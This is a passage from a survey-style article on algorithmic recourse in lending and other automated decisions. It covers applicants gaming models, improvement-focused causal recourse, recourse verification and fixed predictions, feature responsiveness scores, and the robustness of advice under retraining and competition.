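An action that changes the model's decision may not change the outcome the model predicts, such as repayment. Ustun and his co-authors had warned that a flipset might lead people into loans they couldn't repay. Karimi's causal model doesn't prevent this, because it covers how features affect one another but not how they affect repayment.

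König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a car insurer. Defensive drivers tend to buy minivans, so the insurer's model predicts lower risk for minivan owners. A reckless driver could buy a minivan and get a cheaper policy without driving any better. This is gaming, an action that improves the score but not the outcome. Once enough reckless drivers have done this, owning a minivan no longer indicates careful driving. The insurer retrains its model, and the next driver who follows the old advice to buy a minivan doesn't get a cheaper policy.

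König and his co-authors would recommend only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome. They would still give people who want to contest a decision a full explanation of the model, including the parts that others could game. Their definition needs a complete causal model of the outcome as well as the features, which is even more than Karimi's method requires. A looser version allows any action on a cause of the outcome.

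In a later paper, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, they put improvement first. Their method finds the cheapest action that gives a person a high enough probability $\gamma$ of a good outcome, and approval follows if the model can recognise the improvement. Suppose the model's average score for people who take the action equals $\gamma$, and it approves scores above $t$. Approved people score at most 1 and the rest at most $t$, so if $\eta$ is the share approved, $\gamma \leq \eta + (1-\eta)t$. Rearranging gives

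$$\eta \ \geq\ \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With a 95 per cent chance of improvement and a threshold of 0.5, at least 90 per cent of people get approved.

The authors compared this method with counterfactual explanations and Karimi's causal recourse on four simulated datasets. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from its causes, such as a degree, and from signs of it, such as activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The two older methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). These changes got applicants accepted but did not make them better programmers. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience.

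Wherever applicants could benefit from gaming the model, the older methods improved almost nobody's real outcome, and retrained models often rejected people who had followed those methods' advice. These results complicate Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's proposal that institutions honour old advice. König and colleagues argue that if the advice was to game the model, the institution has promised to keep making a mistake. But a degree takes far more effort than a few commits, and an applicant who only needs to get past a bad model may reasonably prefer the commits. König and colleagues concede that gaming can be justified when a model's task is morally questionable.

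### Recourse for a whole population

Even advice that improves people's chances of repaying can make a lender's decisions less accurate. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) prove this in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* for a model that makes the fewest possible errors, when people make the smallest change that gets them approved. Suppose such a model refuses 100 people who each have a 10 per cent chance of repaying. It is wrong about roughly 10 of them. If all 100 follow the advice, they reach the decision boundary, where the chance of repaying is 50 per cent. The lender then approves them all and is wrong about roughly 50 of them.

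In the paper's worked example, the error rate rises from about 0.1 to 0.31 when people truly improve, and to 0.5 when they only game the model. It also rose in most experiments on real census and home-loan data, although the researchers had to estimate the new outcomes with another model. In one exception, the error rate on the census data fell from 0.15 to 0.05 with a particular type of model and recourse method.

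Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form is not reliably beneficial. But their measure treats a default and a wrongly refused loan as equally bad, and doesn't count the improvement itself as a benefit. In the example of the 100 people, none had a loan before, and 50 now repay one. Whether that is worth 50 defaults depends on what a default costs the lender and the borrower. The authors suggest measuring the effects on the two parties separately in future work.

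The result also depends on people stopping at the boundary. If the same 100 people took actions that gave each a 95 per cent chance of repaying, as the improvement-focused method can require, the lender would be wrong about only five. The obstacle is again that finding those actions requires causal knowledge.

A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also raise its threshold in advance, so that the same people get loans as before. If applicants are only gaming the model, they do extra work and gain nothing. If they improve, the lender makes fewer errors, but some borrowers have to become safer to get a loan they would otherwise have received without improving.

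Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens when the lender keeps retraining. They look for a stable model, one that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people who have followed its advice. In their set-up the model gives each feature a weight, listed in $w$, and the recommended action is

$$a^* = \frac{\kappa}{2}\,C^{-1} G_x\,w,$$

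where $C$ contains the costs of changing each feature, $G_x$ describes how changes spread from one feature to others, and a larger $\kappa$ means that people respond more strongly. A separate term, $G_y$, describes how actions affect the true outcome, and the lender takes it into account when retraining.

The authors prove that repeated retraining settles if people's responses are weak enough. In their experiments, the proof applies only when $\kappa$ is below about 0.00000001, but retraining often settled at far higher values. On simulated loans, it failed to settle when $\kappa$ was 5 or higher, while on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, it settled at every value they tried. The stable models predicted outcomes better than a model trained without accounting for people's responses, and their advantage grew as the responses became stronger.

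The abstract also reports that accounting for causes reduces the incentive to game the model, but the experiments measure prediction errors and the spread of actions across features rather than gaming directly. The formula for $a^*$ doesn't include $G_y$, so the advice is still chosen to improve the score, and any shift towards real improvement can only come through the retrained weights. The formula also omits the person's own features $x$, so every applicant receives the same advice.

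## From advising people to auditing models: Ustun's work since 2023

Most criticism of Ustun's 2019 method concerned the advice it gave. The method could also prove that a person had no recourse, but only for linear models. In 2023 Ustun and three colleagues set the advice aside and extended this proof to other kinds of model. Their paper, *Prediction Without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych et al., 2023), distinguishes recourse provision, which gives a person actions that would change the decision, from recourse verification, which tests whether any such action exists. If none exists, the person has a fixed prediction, meaning that nothing they are allowed to do can change the model's output.

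Verification checks whether a refused person has a permitted action that would lead to approval. The method returns "Yes" if it finds such an action and "No" if it proves that none exists. Otherwise it abstains. Most software that suggests changes cannot establish a "No" because its search is incomplete.

Such software can fail in two ways. It may return a loophole, a recommendation that breaks the rules on what the person can change, or it may have a blindspot and find no recommendation although a valid one exists. Kothari and colleagues consider loopholes more harmful. The lender gets an error message when there is a blindspot, but a loophole can go straight into a letter that tells someone to make a change they can't make.

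### Listing everything a person could become

The new method starts from the person rather than the model. It builds a reachable set, which contains all the feature values a person with features $x$ can arrive at through the actions in their action set $A(x)$:

$$R_A(x) = \{x + a \mid a \in A(x)\}.$$

A solver finds the smallest permitted change, records the resulting point, rules that change out and searches again until no permitted changes are left. The auditor then runs the model on every point in the list. If the model approves any point, the auditor answers "Yes". If it refuses every point, the auditor answers "No" when the list is complete and abstains when it is not.

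The auditor only needs the model's outputs, so the method works for neural networks and other models too complicated to write into an integer program. The auditor can also reuse the same list for every model the lender is considering. But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of features, so Kothari and colleagues split the features into groups that no constraint links and list each group's possible combinations separately. If three groups have 10, 20 and 5 possible combinations, the solver has to find only 35 combinations instead of 1,000, although the auditor may still have to run the model on all 1,000.

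Sometimes the auditor can skip even that step, because the model's error rate is enough to show that an applicant has a route to approval. Suppose 10 per cent of the good borrowers in a dataset have features that a particular applicant could acquire. A model that refused her whichever of those features she acquired would also refuse all those borrowers. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 10 per cent of good borrowers must therefore offer her some route to approval.

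The paper illustrates fixed predictions with 150 loan applicants and two yes/no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but never back.

| Applicants | Would default | Would repay | Most accurate decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time, under 60 | 10 | 25 | Approve | 10 |
| First-time, 60 or over | 11 | 25 | Approve | 11 |
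| Reapplying, under 60 | 12 | 25 | Approve | 12 |
| Reapplying, 60 or over | 27 | 15 | Refuse | 15 |

The most accurate model makes 48 errors. It refuses all 42 older reapplicants, 15 of whom would repay. None of the 42 can change the result, because their reachable set contains only the features they already have, so the lender can give them recourse only by approving them as they are. Approving all 42 raises the number of errors to 60, because the lender makes 27 bad loans in this group instead of wrongly refusing 15 people.

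Kothari and colleagues think that access to credit and jobs is worth protecting even at some loss. They add that the loss may be smaller than it looks, since lenders see repayment records only for people they approve. Someone who can do nothing to change a refusal never gets to show that they would have repaid.

### Fixed predictions in credit data

The researchers ran their tests on three public credit datasets, including the German and givemecredit data from the 2019 experiments. They used only constraints that apply to everyone, such as that age cannot fall and that a longer account history makes a person correspondingly older. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression model and two models that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and a random forest. The table shows the share of refused people who had no recourse.

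| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (heloc) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| givemecredit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest predicted almost equally well, so a lender could have shut out fewer people by choosing XGBoost. On the givemecredit data, the random forest shut out far fewer people than XGBoost. No type of model is reliably safer, so a lender has to check each one.

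With logistic regression on the home equity data, the 2019 method gave impossible recommendations to 41.1 per cent of refused people, because it could enforce limits on single features but not the links between them. When the researchers required only that features take whole values and move in permitted directions, about 99 per cent of people appeared to have recourse, but only 77.8 per cent actually did under the full set of constraints. DiCE, a popular tool for generating counterfactual explanations, gave impossible recommendations to 42.1 per cent of the people XGBoost refused. It found no recommendation for another 42.7 per cent, about half of whom had recourse.

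"Impossible" here means that a recommendation breaks the constraints the researchers wrote down. Nobody observed applicants trying to follow the advice.

### How far verification answers the critics

Verification needs no cost function, because it looks for any action that works, not the easiest one. Kothari and colleagues present this as part of the task's definition, but it also avoids the January 2020 objections to measuring everyone's effort with the same cost function. The university applicant has recourse whether she finds it easier to raise her grades or her SAT score. However, a "Yes" may depend on an action that hardly anyone could manage. The 2019 audits reported costs partly to expose such cases, which a "Yes" alone does not reveal.

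Kothari and colleagues also say that auditors should use the test to flag harmful models and never to certify safe ones. Each person faces the universal constraints plus some of their own, such as an illness or a debt they cannot pay down. These personal constraints can only shrink the reachable set, so a model that rejects every point in the larger set also rejects every point in the smaller one. A "No" therefore holds for every individual, but a "Yes" may not hold for someone who cannot reach the approved point.

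*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* gives an idea of how much a "Yes" can overstate. In its simulation, loan applicants could in principle change four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. A method that knew the true causal equations found successful advice for 95.9 per cent of refused people when each could change all four. The share fell to 79.6 per cent with three features, 53.9 per cent with two and 22 per cent with one. The simulation chose at random which features each person could change, so these figures do not describe real borrowers. The method also had to recommend realistic profiles. Without that requirement, success rates were higher but still fell when people could change fewer features. The study also found differences between social groups in how demanding and realistic the advice was, which had been hidden when the same constraints applied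 to everyone.

These researchers would ask people which features they can change before recommending anything. Kothari and colleagues also allow for this, but argue that an audit can find serious problems without it. A lender doesn't need to interview applicants to discover that its model leaves a fifth of those refused with no way to get approved, but it does need to know about an applicant's life to advise her.

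Verification answers part of the causal critique, because an action set can specify that someone who stops being single becomes married, or that a retired person who returns to work has working days again. An auditor could use the same kind of rule to encode the January 2020 example in which a better-paid job resets the length of employment. But the method handles only effects that are certain. It cannot represent a raise that will probably increase someone's savings by an unknown amount, and Kothari and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

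A mistake in the action set can also make a "No" false. Suppose an auditor treats savings as something people cannot change directly and forgets that a higher salary increases them. The reachable set will then omit people with both a higher salary and higher savings, and the audit may report a fixed refusal for someone who only needs a raise. The proof is valid, but only under the auditor's mistaken constraints. When people disagree about what is possible, the paper recommends repeating the audit with only the constraints everyone accepts. Fewer constraints make the reachable set larger, so a "No" that still holds is more credible. The panels that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano wanted could also debate specific constraints, since anyone can read one such as "a person cannot lose a degree".

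Finally, verification does not check whether an action improves the outcome as well as the score. In content moderation, Kothari and colleagues run the same test and treat "Yes" as bad news, because it means someone can get a harmful post past the filter by changing superficial features. In lending they treat "Yes" as good news, but it could equally mean that an applicant can improve their score without becoming more likely to repay, like the reckless driver with the minivan.

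### Reasons without recourse

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) returned to what lenders tell applicants. Many lenders use SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons they give in an adverse action notice. SHAP treats the features as players in a cooperative game and assigns each a share of the prediction. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the lender's model for inputs close to the applicant's. Both methods estimate how much a feature contributed to the decision, but neither accounts for whether the applicant can change that feature.

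The alternative is to score each feature $j$ by the chance that a random permitted change to it would lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x + a) = +1 \mid a \in A_j(x)\big).$$

Here $A_j(x)$ contains the changes a person can make to feature $j$, along with any side effects. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve her with two loans or none but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so it scores 1, while age scores 0.

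Cheon and colleagues used the same three datasets and listed up to four features for each refused person. With logistic regression on the home equity data, 41 per cent of refused people could get approved by changing one feature, 36.8 per cent had to change several at once, and the remaining 22.2 per cent had fixed predictions. Yet 77.3 per cent of SHAP explanations and 92.7 per cent of LIME explanations contained no feature that could get the person approved on its own. Cheon and colleagues call these "reasons without recourse". Removing features that nobody can change reduced the SHAP figure only to 70.3 per cent.

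SHAP did better on givemecredit, where 46.8 per cent of its lists for the logistic regression model were useless in this sense. Lists chosen by responsiveness contained only useful features on every dataset, but this is true by definition, since the method leaves out any feature that scores zero. Leaving those features out also means most refused people in the home equity data would receive no list.

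The score depends on where the auditor sets the limits, because it gives every permitted change the same weight. One of the paper's examples of a loose limit lets income rise to a billion dollars, in which case almost every random change is an enormous raise. The paper also describes the score as an upper bound on a feature's true responsiveness, because real people face extra constraints, but those constraints can raise the true score. If the 24-year-old could pay off one loan but no more, her only possible change would succeed, and her true score would be 1 instead of 2/3. Only a score of zero is sure to hold under extra constraints, because removing options cannot create a successful one.

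Naming a useful feature may not be enough either. Cheon and colleagues also tested XGBoost on givemecredit, keeping the exact values of features such as income. One applicant was using 99 per cent of her available credit. The model would approve her if she cut this to 66 per cent but not if she cut it to 55 per cent. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would lead to approval was a drop of at least $581. Fewer than 7 per cent of SHAP and LIME explanations included even one feature that could lead to approval on its own, would keep doing so beyond some threshold and had to change in the direction people expect. Barocas and colleagues had warned about models like this in 2020.

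Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who cannot change their predictions and notifying developers or regulators instead. This would spare applicants misleading advice, but US law still entitles them to the principal reasons for a decision. Cheon and colleagues recognise that explanations can help people find discrimination and errors as well as recourse. Their scores help only with recourse, so a lender would also need to give the main reasons, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh proposed for any actionable advice.

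### People who are not in the data

An audit of existing applicants can miss fixed predictions for people who apply later. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng, Ustun and colleagues (2025) check whole regions of possible applicants at once. They call a region confined if everyone in it has a fixed prediction, and responsive if everyone in it has recourse.

Their method, ReVer, searches for the largest confined box. A box is a range of values for each feature, such as "men aged 21 to 25", and it is confined if nobody in it has recourse. To prove that a box is confined, ReVer looks for a way to add up the constraints that produces a contradiction such as $0 \leq -1$. By Farkas' lemma, such a combination exists exactly when a set of linear constraints has no solution. The solver searches for the box and the contradiction together. Features restricted to whole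 numbers need extra care, but the method took less than five seconds on average.

In the home equity data, the researchers defined 155 groups by characteristics that people cannot change. Checking every member of each group in the training data suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6 per cent of the groups, but ReVer could confirm this for only 54.2 per cent. In the other groups that passed the first check, the data did not include anyone with a fixed prediction. Some people with fixed predictions may never exist, since a region can include odd combinations of features, so the gap measures what an auditor cannot rule out, not how many applicants a lender will harm.

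ReVer needs only the model and a description of whom it covers, so it is useful to outsiders. Lawless and colleagues used it on Pennsylvania's sentencing risk score, which adds up points for 37 features, including age and gender, and rates anyone below five points as low-risk. They held age and gender fixed but let everything in a person's criminal history change. No real offender can change their whole history, but assuming they can isolates the effect of age and gender. ReVer found two groups, defined only by age and gender, whose members would not be rated low-risk whatever their criminal history. They say that these people can never get a low-risk rating, which is too strong for those who are ruled out because they are young, since they will get older.

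The method works only for linear models. It could in principle extend to combinations of decision trees, but the authors expect the resulting problems to be too large for current solvers. An auditor of such a model still has to use reachable sets to check people one at a time.

### New models and limited places

All these certificates apply to one fixed model, so a new model can make either a "Yes" or a "No" false. The auditor can reuse the reachable sets to test the new model quickly, but this does not help someone who has already acted on the old advice.

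One response is to recommend larger changes that would satisfy many possible future models, but these can take a lot of effort. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) finds that the required effort sometimes falls by several orders of magnitude if one assumes more restricted changes to the model, instead of letting every weight shift by the maximum amount at once. The effort needed for a guarantee therefore depends heavily on how the lender might change the model.

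In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) object that this approach puts the whole burden on applicants. Across 36 datasets, they found that advice more likely to survive a model update generally moved people towards profiles common among successful applicants, which tend to reflect the majority. It also tended to widen the differences in burden between social groups.

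They propose that lenders share the burden by training several equally accurate models and deploying the one that honours the most advice. If a randomly chosen new model would approve a person with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independently chosen models would do so is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and three models, this is 87.5 per cent. The formula assumes that the lender can pick a model to suit one person, but in practice it must use the same model for everybody. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 or 100 models still kept more advice valid, but sometimes no model kept all of it valid. This is a more practical version of Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's proposal that institutions stand by what they tell people. It also fits well with verification, since a lender could check each candidate model for fixed refusals too.

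Even an unchanged model cannot approve everyone if places are limited. A hundred applicants may each receive a correct "Yes" from a lender with money for ten loans. In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) simulated 200 applicants and 15 lenders, with enough places in total but not always at the lender each applicant could most easily satisfy. On credit data, the best possible matching gave applicants 84.1 per cent of the welfare they would have had if each could use their easiest route. Moving places between lenders could close the gap but would require a central planner.

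Competition over time makes advice even less reliable. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated repeated rounds of applications in which new people kept arriving. When Ustun's 2019 method told people how to reach the latest threshold, only about 40 per cent of those who fully followed the advice and reapplied got in. Higher targets made the advice more reliable, but fewer people reached them. Guaranteeing the advice for five rounds instead of one required even harder changes.

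Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studied a decision-maker that always accepts the same share of applicants, usually the top 40 per cent. If many refused people raise their scores to the old threshold, too many qualify and the threshold goes up. Across four real and two synthetic datasets, aiming for the old threshold took effort but barely improved people's chances compared with doing nothing. Higher targets helped more of them but took more effort. Because the number of places stays the same, each person who gets in this way takes the place of someone who would otherwise have been accepted.
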